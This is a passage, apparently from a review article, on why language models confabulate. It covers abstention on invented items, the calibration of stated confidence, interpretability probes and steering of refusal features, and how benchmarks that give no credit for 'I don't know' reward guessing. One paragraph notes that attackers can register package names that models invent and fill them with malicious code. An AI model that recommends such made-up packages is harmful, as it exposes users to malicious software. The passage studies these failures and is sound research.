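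These estimates are rough because the two sets of questions ask for different things. A model can know about MacArthur but not who relieved him, and then it is sensible to decline. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 48% of the questions it did answer, so many of its refusals were probably wise. Bang and colleagues also requested longer descriptions of things covered in Wikipedia, leaving out the most obscure pages. These requests are more like the questions about foils, and Llama 3.1 8B declined only 22.7% of them. Using them as the real items raises its d′ to 1.87, and those of Mistral 7B and GPT-4o to 1.91 and 3.21. The last two values are unstable because those models each declined only about one request in 750. The two small models still discriminate about equally well, with very different criteria, and GPT-4o still does better than both.

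A model's criterion can also differ by subject. Bang and colleagues found that the Gemma models refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented. If tested only on invented medicines, these models would appear to have excellent knowledge of pharmacy.

Other researchers have found that models differ in discrimination as well as in caution. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave models some tasks that they should carry out and some that they should decline. Their d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a wider range than chance would explain. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) also uses d′ and c to study when models act. Neither study is about invented things, but both measure how well a model tells when to act from when to hold back, which a failure rate on foils can't show.

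It is less clear whether models can tell invented items from real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item. The rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare real items, but only 0.32 with those for common ones. Models may be responding to how unfamiliar an item is, whether or not it exists. The correlation suggests that tests with invented items can indicate how models will treat rare diseases or little-known laws, though it doesn't show that models abstain equally often on invented and rare real items.

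### Models that invent the same things

If a model guessed at random about things that don't exist, other models could not predict its guesses. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one of the four options as correct. One question asked which celestial event, in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith, heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha. Other models then answered the questions with the options shuffled.

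The answering models chose the option marked as correct 54% of the time, where chance would give 25%. When the first model had written a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, agreement rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. Three researchers who tried a sample of 340 questions did much worse than the models. Zhou and colleagues found some clues to the marked option, which was often the longest in questions based on a paragraph, but none explained the level of agreement.

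The agreement probably comes from the text that models learn from. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well before their developers trained them to follow instructions, while most models from before ChatGPT were close to chance. People seem to agree less when they have to invent. Koriat's students named nine different states when they didn't know where Yale was, though they had no options to choose from. When someone checks one model's answer against another's, the two can agree even though both made it up.

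Zhou and colleagues also found a gap like the one in PhantomBench. When asked directly, models could often tell that a paragraph described something fictional. When answering a question about the same concept, they much less often chose an added option saying that it did not exist. The shorter question gave them less information than the paragraph, so their failure on it is less surprising. In the main experiment, the instructions to give only an answer also discouraged refusals. Even so, Claude 3 Opus declined more than half of the questions that models wrote without a paragraph, but only 13% of those based on one.

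Different models also make up some of the same things, and this can do harm. When models write code, they sometimes call for packages (ready-made pieces of software) that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malicious code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 104 package names that all five had invented. The five models invented packages at overall rates similar to those of the best commercial models of 2024.

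### The latest models

People who use commercial chatbots may see fewer confabulations about invented things than these tests suggest. Jung and Gonen noticed that such systems often search the web first, and that finding nothing helps them abstain. The two researchers expect web search to be less effective for rare real things, for languages other than English, and in hospitals or government offices that don't allow searches.

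Some developers have also made their models more willing to object. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench contains 100 nonsensical questions from five fields. According to Steel.dev, three models judge each answer as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until late 2025, models from every developer accepted at least half of such questions. New Claude models then began to push back on more than 70%. The model-comparison site Arena attributes the change to Anthropic's training choices, and notes that extended reasoning made most other developers' models worse at detecting nonsense.

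Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an analysis of 8,000 answers, argues that the test does not separate noticing nonsense from refusing to engage with it, so a model that sees the problem but tries to be helpful can score badly. Like the 1972 consumer survey, the test contains no real items, so a model that objected to everything would score perfectly.

The broadest independent test of current confabulation rates is AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions that do have answers. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones and lose nothing for declining. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the company's ranking with 44. In October, Artificial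 Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public and added new ones, so later scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

On the revised test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of its answers right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next at 8%. On the earlier version, a model with about one billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. Models that small can't store many obscure facts, so they must reach these rates by declining nearly everything they can't answer. A model could likewise reach 4% either by declining only the questions it can't answer or by declining every question that looks hard. The only way to tell is to check how often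 it declines questions it could have answered.

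## Can a language model tell what it knows from what it does not?

A model that declines only the questions it would get wrong must have some way of telling them from the rest. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an influential early paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), argued that models have one. According to *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), the 2022 paper showed that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could estimate the probability that their own answers were right. Researchers have since compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy, and have looked inside models for a judgement of whether an answer is right.

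### Stated confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in any training text. Five models answered the questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. People recruited online each did the same for ten questions of this kind.

The people got 66% right and on average thought they had got 70% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people. But all five models overestimated their own accuracy, from 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. The models stated similar levels of confidence even though their accuracy differed widely.

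When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But each ten-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about five points for people and about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1. At 50% confidence, people were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident.

Sun and colleagues interpret this steep slope as a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, since the models were most overconfident where they were least sure. But the slope also means that small differences in a model's stated confidence correspond to large differences in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it states 100%, and 55% of the time when it states 90%. It is poorly calibrated, but a user who knew these rates could still tell which of its answers were more likely to be right.

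Moore and Healy (2008) found that people tend to underestimate their scores on easy tests and overestimate them on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in three models, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

They also found that answering affects confidence. Claude 3 Sonnet answered expert-level physics questions in sets of ten and estimated how many it had got right. It got 24% right, and its estimates were off by 65 percentage points on average. When the researchers asked it only how many it could answer, and collected the answers separately, the error fell to 17 points. Koriat's students were likewise much more confident when a wrong answer had come to mind than when nothing had. But the models may simply state lower numbers when they haven't answered. In college biology, where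 Claude got about 90% right, its error rose from 8 points to 17 when it gave its estimate separately. Only GPT-4o's estimates clearly became more sensitive to difficulty when given separately.

Stated confidence also depends on the persona a model is given. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated more confidence as experts than as laymen, although their accuracy was similar. Some of a model's stated confidence therefore reflects how confident such a speaker would be expected to sound, not any monitoring of what the model knows.

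*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Its graphs show the models overrating themselves most in rare languages such as COBOL and Ceylon, and weaker models overrating themselves more than GPT-4o. The statistical objection to the human effect applies here too. If a model states 85% confidence for every language, it will be five points too low where it gets 90% right and 35 points too high where it gets 50% right, even if it is equally bad at judging its answers in both. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical. Its correlations don't help, because they run in the opposite direction from its graphs, and those across the 37 languages are identical to those across the six models.

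### Searching instead of answering

Many chatbots can search the web, and choosing to search may reflect a judgement that memory isn't enough. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested this with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about widely known facts, and half were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, probably after the models' training had ended. One of the news questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

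GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the general questions. But 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as "2025" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a clue and 82% of those without one, and Grok searched on 99% and 77%. So the models partly relied on the wording, much as people rely on familiar words in a question. Their searches on news questions without a clue suggest that they also responded to something else, though that could be the subject matter rather than a judgement about their own memory.

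Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. When it didn't, it chose "not enough information" 59% of the time, although it could have looked for the answer. It almost never abstained on the general questions when tested without search, so it seems to have distinguished the two kinds of question. Its failure to search more often looks like a failure of control, but only in the choice to search, since abstaining is also a way of acting on doubt. Faults in the testing software made the search results for two other products, from Google and Anthropic, impossible to interpret.

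### How researchers look inside

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the model's activity at a token is a list of numbers called a vector. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the vector has 2,304 numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors. They record the vector x for many questions that the model can answer and many that it can't. They then choose weights w so that the weighted sum w · x tends to be higher for one group than for the other. If the probe also sorts new questions correctly, the model's activity contains information about whether it can answer. Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUC, the probability that a random question from that group scores higher than a random question from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation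 gives 1.

The model need not use the information that a probe finds. A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure even though the patient can't feel it. To learn whether a signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. In one method, called steering, they add a multiple α of some direction d to the activity,

x_new = x + αd,

and let the model continue from there. They can also remove a direction, or copy activity from one run of the model into another. Outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public, so most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

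### Known names and the default refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes the model's activity as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories.

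One of the unknown-name features responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while a known-name feature responded to the real titles, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". In these examples, the features distinguished real titles from invented ones made of familiar words. A student who claims to know "plates of parallax" because both nouns are familiar fails to make that kind of distinction.

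To test whether these features affect the model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of them, as well as a question about where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common. The model normally declined to give the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with the known-name feature strengthened, it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

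These pushes were about twice as large as the model's ordinary activity, so they are better evidence of what a feature can do than of what it usually does. In a more informative test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also seem to affect how Gemma retrieves facts. When Gemma completes a fact, its early layers gather the parts of the name at the name's last token. Components called attention heads then copy facts from there to where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too. The researchers had found the features in Gemma's base version, before chat training, which suggests that chat training connected refusal to a recognition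 signal the model already had.

The signal had much less influence on the model's statements about itself. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly. The researchers also looked for features that could tell right answers from wrong ones on questions the chat model did answer. The best feature reached an AUC of only 0.73. This model seems to monitor whether it recognises a name much better than whether it knows a particular fact about it.

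In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a question activates features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, by default, lead it to say it can't answer. If the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress this refusal and the model retrieves "basketball". An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves the refusal in place. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model confabulated, saying that Batkin played chess.

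A familiar name can switch off the refusal even if the model doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The Anthropic researchers suggest that recognising his name suppressed the refusal, and that the model then produced a plausible title because it had no correct one to retrieve.

Koriat's students made a similar mistake when they recognised the name Yale and guessed at its state. On this account, the fault in both cases lies in monitoring, because recognising the name triggers an answer even when the fact is not known.

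The processes behind the two mistakes may still differ. Familiarity seems to prompt people to search their memory, whereas in Claude it removes a refusal that chat training probably helped create. Claude's mechanism may also explain why models in PhantomBench accepted invented names more often when the names resembled real ones, but researchers have traced it for only a few names.

### Detecting a fake without refusing

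In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUC 1.00). Yet in a larger test, the model made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things.

The researchers tried to make the model act on this difference. They shifted its activity in the direction that led from its average on real items to its average on invented ones, but the model refused less often. They also amplified a feature that responded to unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, and the refusal rate didn't change. Shifting the activity along a direction based on words that open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", did reduce made-up answers, from about 70% to about 40%.

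They then turned that direction 15 degrees towards refusal words such as "cannot" and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. Each group of invented items had just 30 questions, so these percentages are rough.

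The "perfect detection" of invented items may partly come from their strange spelling. A measure of each name's initial vector, taken before the model had processed it, identified invented items with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues reply that one component also separated well-known real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by strange spelling.

Amplifying a feature for unfamiliar names did nothing here, which is also puzzling because Ferrando and colleagues had made the same model refuse almost everything by amplifying such a feature. Their feature was in the middle layers, and they amplified it at the name itself as well as at the end of the question. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature near the end of the network. A signal may affect the answer in earlier layers and remain readable in later ones, where it no longer has any effect. If so, a failed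 intervention at one point doesn't show that the model never uses the signal.

*Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a blog post about Llama 3.1 8B, describes a similar separation. The model had separate representations of whether a question had an answer and of its own tendency to abstain. The post compares this to "vincible ignorance", the religious idea of a person who knows what is right and consciously decides against it. But separate representations don't show a conscious decision, because a faulty link between them would produce the same pattern.

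### Answering outweighs abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answerable and unanswerable questions from three collections. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing.

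Before producing its first token, a model scores every possible token. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a token that would begin an abstention from the highest score for any other token. A positive result means the model leans towards answering. The direction of the lean matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The average AUC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions was 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

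The researchers then trained an adjustable gate for each attention head and each of the other main components to see which ones affected the balance between answering and abstaining. A median of 5% of the components did. Those that favoured answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering.

Amplifying either group changed how often the models leaned towards answering. The table uses averages over the ten models for amplification of up to three times, and d′ and c are calculated here from them. A hit is leaning towards answering an answerable question, and a false alarm is leaning towards answering an unanswerable one.

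| | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.0% | 29.6% | 1.00 | +0.03 |
| Answering components amplified | 79.0% | 41.8% | 1.01 | −0.30 |
| Abstaining components amplified | 58.5% | 19.7% | 1.07 | +0.32 |

Both changes moved the criterion and left discrimination almost unchanged, much as a harsher or milder penalty does with people. Amplifying the abstaining components made the models more likely to abstain on all questions, including those they could answer.

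The same components contain more information than the models use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' activity to decide whether to answer or abstain. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own leaning, and it wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% for the models. A classifier trained on randomly chosen components did about as well as the models. The improvement shrank from 12.2 points to 6.9 on two new collections of questions, so part of it may come from learning what unanswerable questions look like in the original collections.

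Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. Their classifier supports that explanation for some of the errors, since it avoids them by using information already in the model. But the classifier still got almost a fifth of the questions wrong, so it doesn't show that every error has this cause.

### A judgement that comes after the answer

In these studies, researchers looked for a signal before the model answered, but some monitoring happens afterwards. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let the model answer again.

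The model got 75.5% right at first. It then confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 1.67 and a criterion of −1.34, so the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well but was very ready to approve both. Among the wrong answers, the model's stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject (AUC 0.74), but the probabilities it had given to the words of the answer did not (AUC 0.48).

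A probe did much better on the same task, with an AUC of 0.96. It used the model's activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the request to check it. The model's verdict was therefore largely settled by then. The probe had learned to predict that verdict rather than whether the answer was correct. When it predicts that the model will accept a wrong answer, the natural interpretation is that the model's monitoring has failed, though there might be signs of the error elsewhere in its activity.

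Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this activity. On another 1,000 questions, they replaced the tokens of each answer with averages, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity at the line break in one middle layer raised d′ to 0.89. Restoring it at two later positions had no effect, even though a probe could read the verdict there too. Removing the activity at the line break alone had no effect either, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

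A judgement that forms after an answer can't prevent it, just as a person may nod along to an unfamiliar name and realise too late that they don't know it. A model can still use the judgement if it gets another turn. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, but when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to act on such signals when they go back and revise a step.

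### Words that a model knows but cannot produce

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the knowledge is missing. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but may know its first letter and recognise it at once. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in six models by giving them definitions and asking for the word. When asked to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it picked "unilateralism" when given four options. When told that the word began with u, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

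They repeated this with every English word that a model had failed to produce 21 times and had either clearly recognised or clearly failed to recognise. Another 20 attempts without a hint produced the right word for 11.2% of these words. The figure was 61.6% when the hint was the correct first letter and 4.8% when it was a wrong letter. The models may have retrieved a stored word, or searched among words with that letter for one that fitted the definition. Either way, they had enough information to produce words they had repeatedly failed to name. The same kind of hint recovered only 2% of the answers in a test of 300 facts that weren't about words.

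The models' reports didn't reveal this state. They could reply that they felt they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, and they were about equally likely to do so whether or not they could recognise it. When a model rated from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it would recognise the word, the rating was no better than chance at predicting whether the model could name the word. Measures that Xia and colleagues calculated from the model's outputs and internal activity did predict whether it could name the word, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.84.

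But even those measures may not reflect self-knowledge. The other five models' failures on a word were a better predictor of a model's own failure than any probe of its activity. A probe can succeed by detecting that a word is hard for models in general. This is a problem for many probing studies, because the questions one model can't answer are usually hard for other models too.

### Is any of this bluffing?

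Bluffing requires both awareness and an aim, so a model that makes up facts about invented things is not necessarily bluffing, even if its activity distinguishes them from real ones. The signal that Galeone and colleagues found is poor evidence of either awareness or an aim, since strengthening it made the model refuse less often. The components that Nguyen and colleagues found are a better candidate for such evidence because they push the model towards abstaining and are overridden by a stronger push towards answering. That pattern could come from a motive to please or from a habit of answering that involves no aim.

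To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the model's internal signal under different incentives for making a false claim, which none of these studies did.

A model can have this signal and still make up an answer. In a small test, the activity of both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B distinguished invented things from real ones. Llama declined every question about an invented thing, but Gemma made up answers to most of them. The difference most likely comes from how their developers trained them.

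## Do language models guess because guessing is rewarded?

If training explains why some models decline to answer where others make things up, something in the training must favour making things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing a hard exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

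Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI, claim that a model that learns to imitate text will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. Separately, they claim that developers then judge models by tests that give no points for "I don't know", so models that guess score higher. They published a revised version in Nature the following year (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

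### Errors from error-free text

A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to chat, could avoid all false statements by repeating only its training text or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict new text badly. People who write about someone's birthday usually give a date, so a model that imitates them has to give dates too, even for people who don't appear in its training text.

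Kalai and colleagues prove their claim by linking it to a simpler task, which is to classify statements as valid or invalid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from true text like the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. We count a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

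error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of real text.

A model can fail the test by accepting a falsehood. This means it gives the falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it will produce that falsehood more than 1/|E| of the time. The same falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which explains the factor of 2. A model can also fail by rejecting a true statement. If δ is small, the model gives the statements it rejects about as much total probability as real text does. Each true statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, so together they take up only a little of this total, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

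Everyone has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it states will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small too, because training would correct a model that could predict text better just by scaling these probabilities up or down. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that concerns the probability of text, not the confidence a model states.

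Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Likewise, about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never read, and a guess will almost always be wrong. The errors therefore need not concern the people whose birthdays appear once.

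The exact theorem subtracts some small terms from the 20%. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It comes to about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. The theorem still holds when the training text includes people saying they don't know. It doesn't apply to facts that appear often, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong.

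Nothing rewards guessing during pretraining. The base model gives a date because the people who wrote its training text gave dates, and most of them knew the dates they gave. It is imitating how those people wrote, unlike a student who bluffs to hide ignorance.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Developers could then teach the model to abstain, but they haven't fully succeeded. To explain why, Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A abstains whenever it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, Model B will score higher, just as a student should never leave a blank when wrong answers lose no points.

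"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up details. Language models grade answers on four of the ten benchmarks, so a bluff may sometimes pass as a right answer, as Metzger's did at Harvard.

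The Nature version compares two real models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

The survey shows what benchmarks reward, but not how much they shape models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues say evaluations influence models through developers, who use the scores to choose training data, designs and algorithms. That is plausible, but their own example shows that developers can resist the pressure to score well. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining slightly lowered its accuracy. Only experiments that change the reward during training can measure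 how strong the pressure is.

### Is confabulation inevitable?

Some critics think scoring is a side issue. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination results from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and that incentives affect only the form it takes. On this view, the fix is to add a statement-checking component to the architecture.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that every possible model must hallucinate. Its first proof lists all models and all questions, then defines the truth so that the right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program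 will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

Kalai and colleagues respond to such arguments by saying that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that never confabulates is easy to build, though it would be of little use. It could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know".

The proofs by Mohsin and colleagues don't refute this, because they show only that no model can answer everything correctly. They leave open whether a model could avoid false claims by abstaining. Like most benchmarks, they in effect give no credit for abstaining. The first proof counts "I don't know" as wrong because it differs from the right answer, and the other allows the model to say only yes or no.

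The objection about architecture has a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues derive their lower bound without assuming a transformer, so it would also apply to a different design. A false claim is also part of a model's output, so if the model abstains where it used to confabulate, the user is no longer misled, even though the model knows no more than before.

Still, the critics are right to doubt that better scoring would be enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on his work with Kalai, Vempala presents penalties for errors as a way to eliminate hallucinations. As with students, penalties could work only if models can tell which of their answers are wrong.

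### Do models answer less when errors cost points?

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state their scoring in the question. A prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because it will lose 9 points for a wrong answer, as in an exam with negative marking.

Such prompts also test the comparison with students. Koriat and Goldsmith's students answered fewer questions under the harsher penalty. If models guess strategically, as a sensible student would on an exam, they should also answer fewer questions when the prompt mentions a penalty.

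Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models questions from three benchmarks and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering nearly every question even as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models in the comparison lost points on average, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

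GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence on these questions was 51%, but when a wrong answer loses 10 points, answering makes sense only above the break-even point of 91%. The model acted in line with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence to decide, which made no real difference. When the researchers made the decisions for the models by applying the break-even rule to their stated confidence, every model's losses shrank.

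Language models often answer when refusing would score better, even though they can do the arithmetic. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested models from 2024 under a rule that gave nothing for a right answer and took away a point for a wrong one. Refusing was always the best choice, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. When offered a pure gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

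Wu and colleagues suspected that models have the necessary skills but fail to combine them. They split the task into separate prompts, in which the model first answered, then stated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. On the science questions, with 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's average score rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Putting the same steps into a single prompt didn't help. This looks like a failure of control, since the model could use its judgement when separate prompts made it do so.

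More capable models do respond to a stated scoring rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested four leading models from late 2025 on the SimpleQA questions, with and without stating the rule. The models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose. Under scoring equivalent to gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for an error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained less. But under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they were still answering too often.

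### Does the prompt change the criterion or the sorting?

Answering less is useful only if most of the answers the model withholds are wrong. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this. Its prompt asks for a confidence rating, states how many points each outcome is worth and adds five principles, such as always telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model. Whenever the model says "I don't know", it must then give its best guess, so the researchers learn whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one. Higham similarly made students go back and guess.

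The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure facts. The values of d′, c and the break-even points are calculated here from the payoffs and rates that Zong and colleagues report. A hit is a right answer, and a false alarm is a wrong one.

| Points for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Answer if p is above | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | d′ | c |
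|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 90.0% | 51.9% | 1.23 | −0.66 |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 1.32 | −0.91 |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 90.6% | 52.6% | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 67.7% | 22.4% | 1.22 | +0.15 |
| +1 / −1 / +0.4, plus the five principles | 0.70 | 80.8% | 36.4% | 1.22 | −0.26 |

Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 had practically no effect. Offering 40 points for "I don't know" had a large effect, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions, whereas a player trying to maximize points would have answered none. The five principles, which carry no points, also made the model more cautious.

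d′ stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 throughout, so the prompts changed how readily GPT-5 mini answered but did not make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Zong and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they measure the quality of abstention as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which rose from 0.38 to 0.44 with the principles. But this difference also rises when a model that answers too readily moves its threshold towards the middle, even if its discrimination stays the same.

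Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did get better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones when Zong and colleagues used their full prompt instead of a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. It answered about 70% of the questions under both prompts, but with the full prompt it gave more of its right answers (87.9% instead of 83.6%) and fewer of its wrong ones (49.9% instead of 53.0%). This raises d′ from 0.90 to 1.17.

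Asking for a confidence rating may be what helps. When the researchers left that request out of GPT-5 mini's prompt, the model answered only a quarter of the questions, and d′ fell to about 1.0, estimated from their rounded figures. Making the model state a judgement may help it act on that judgement, as with the separate prompts Wu and colleagues used.

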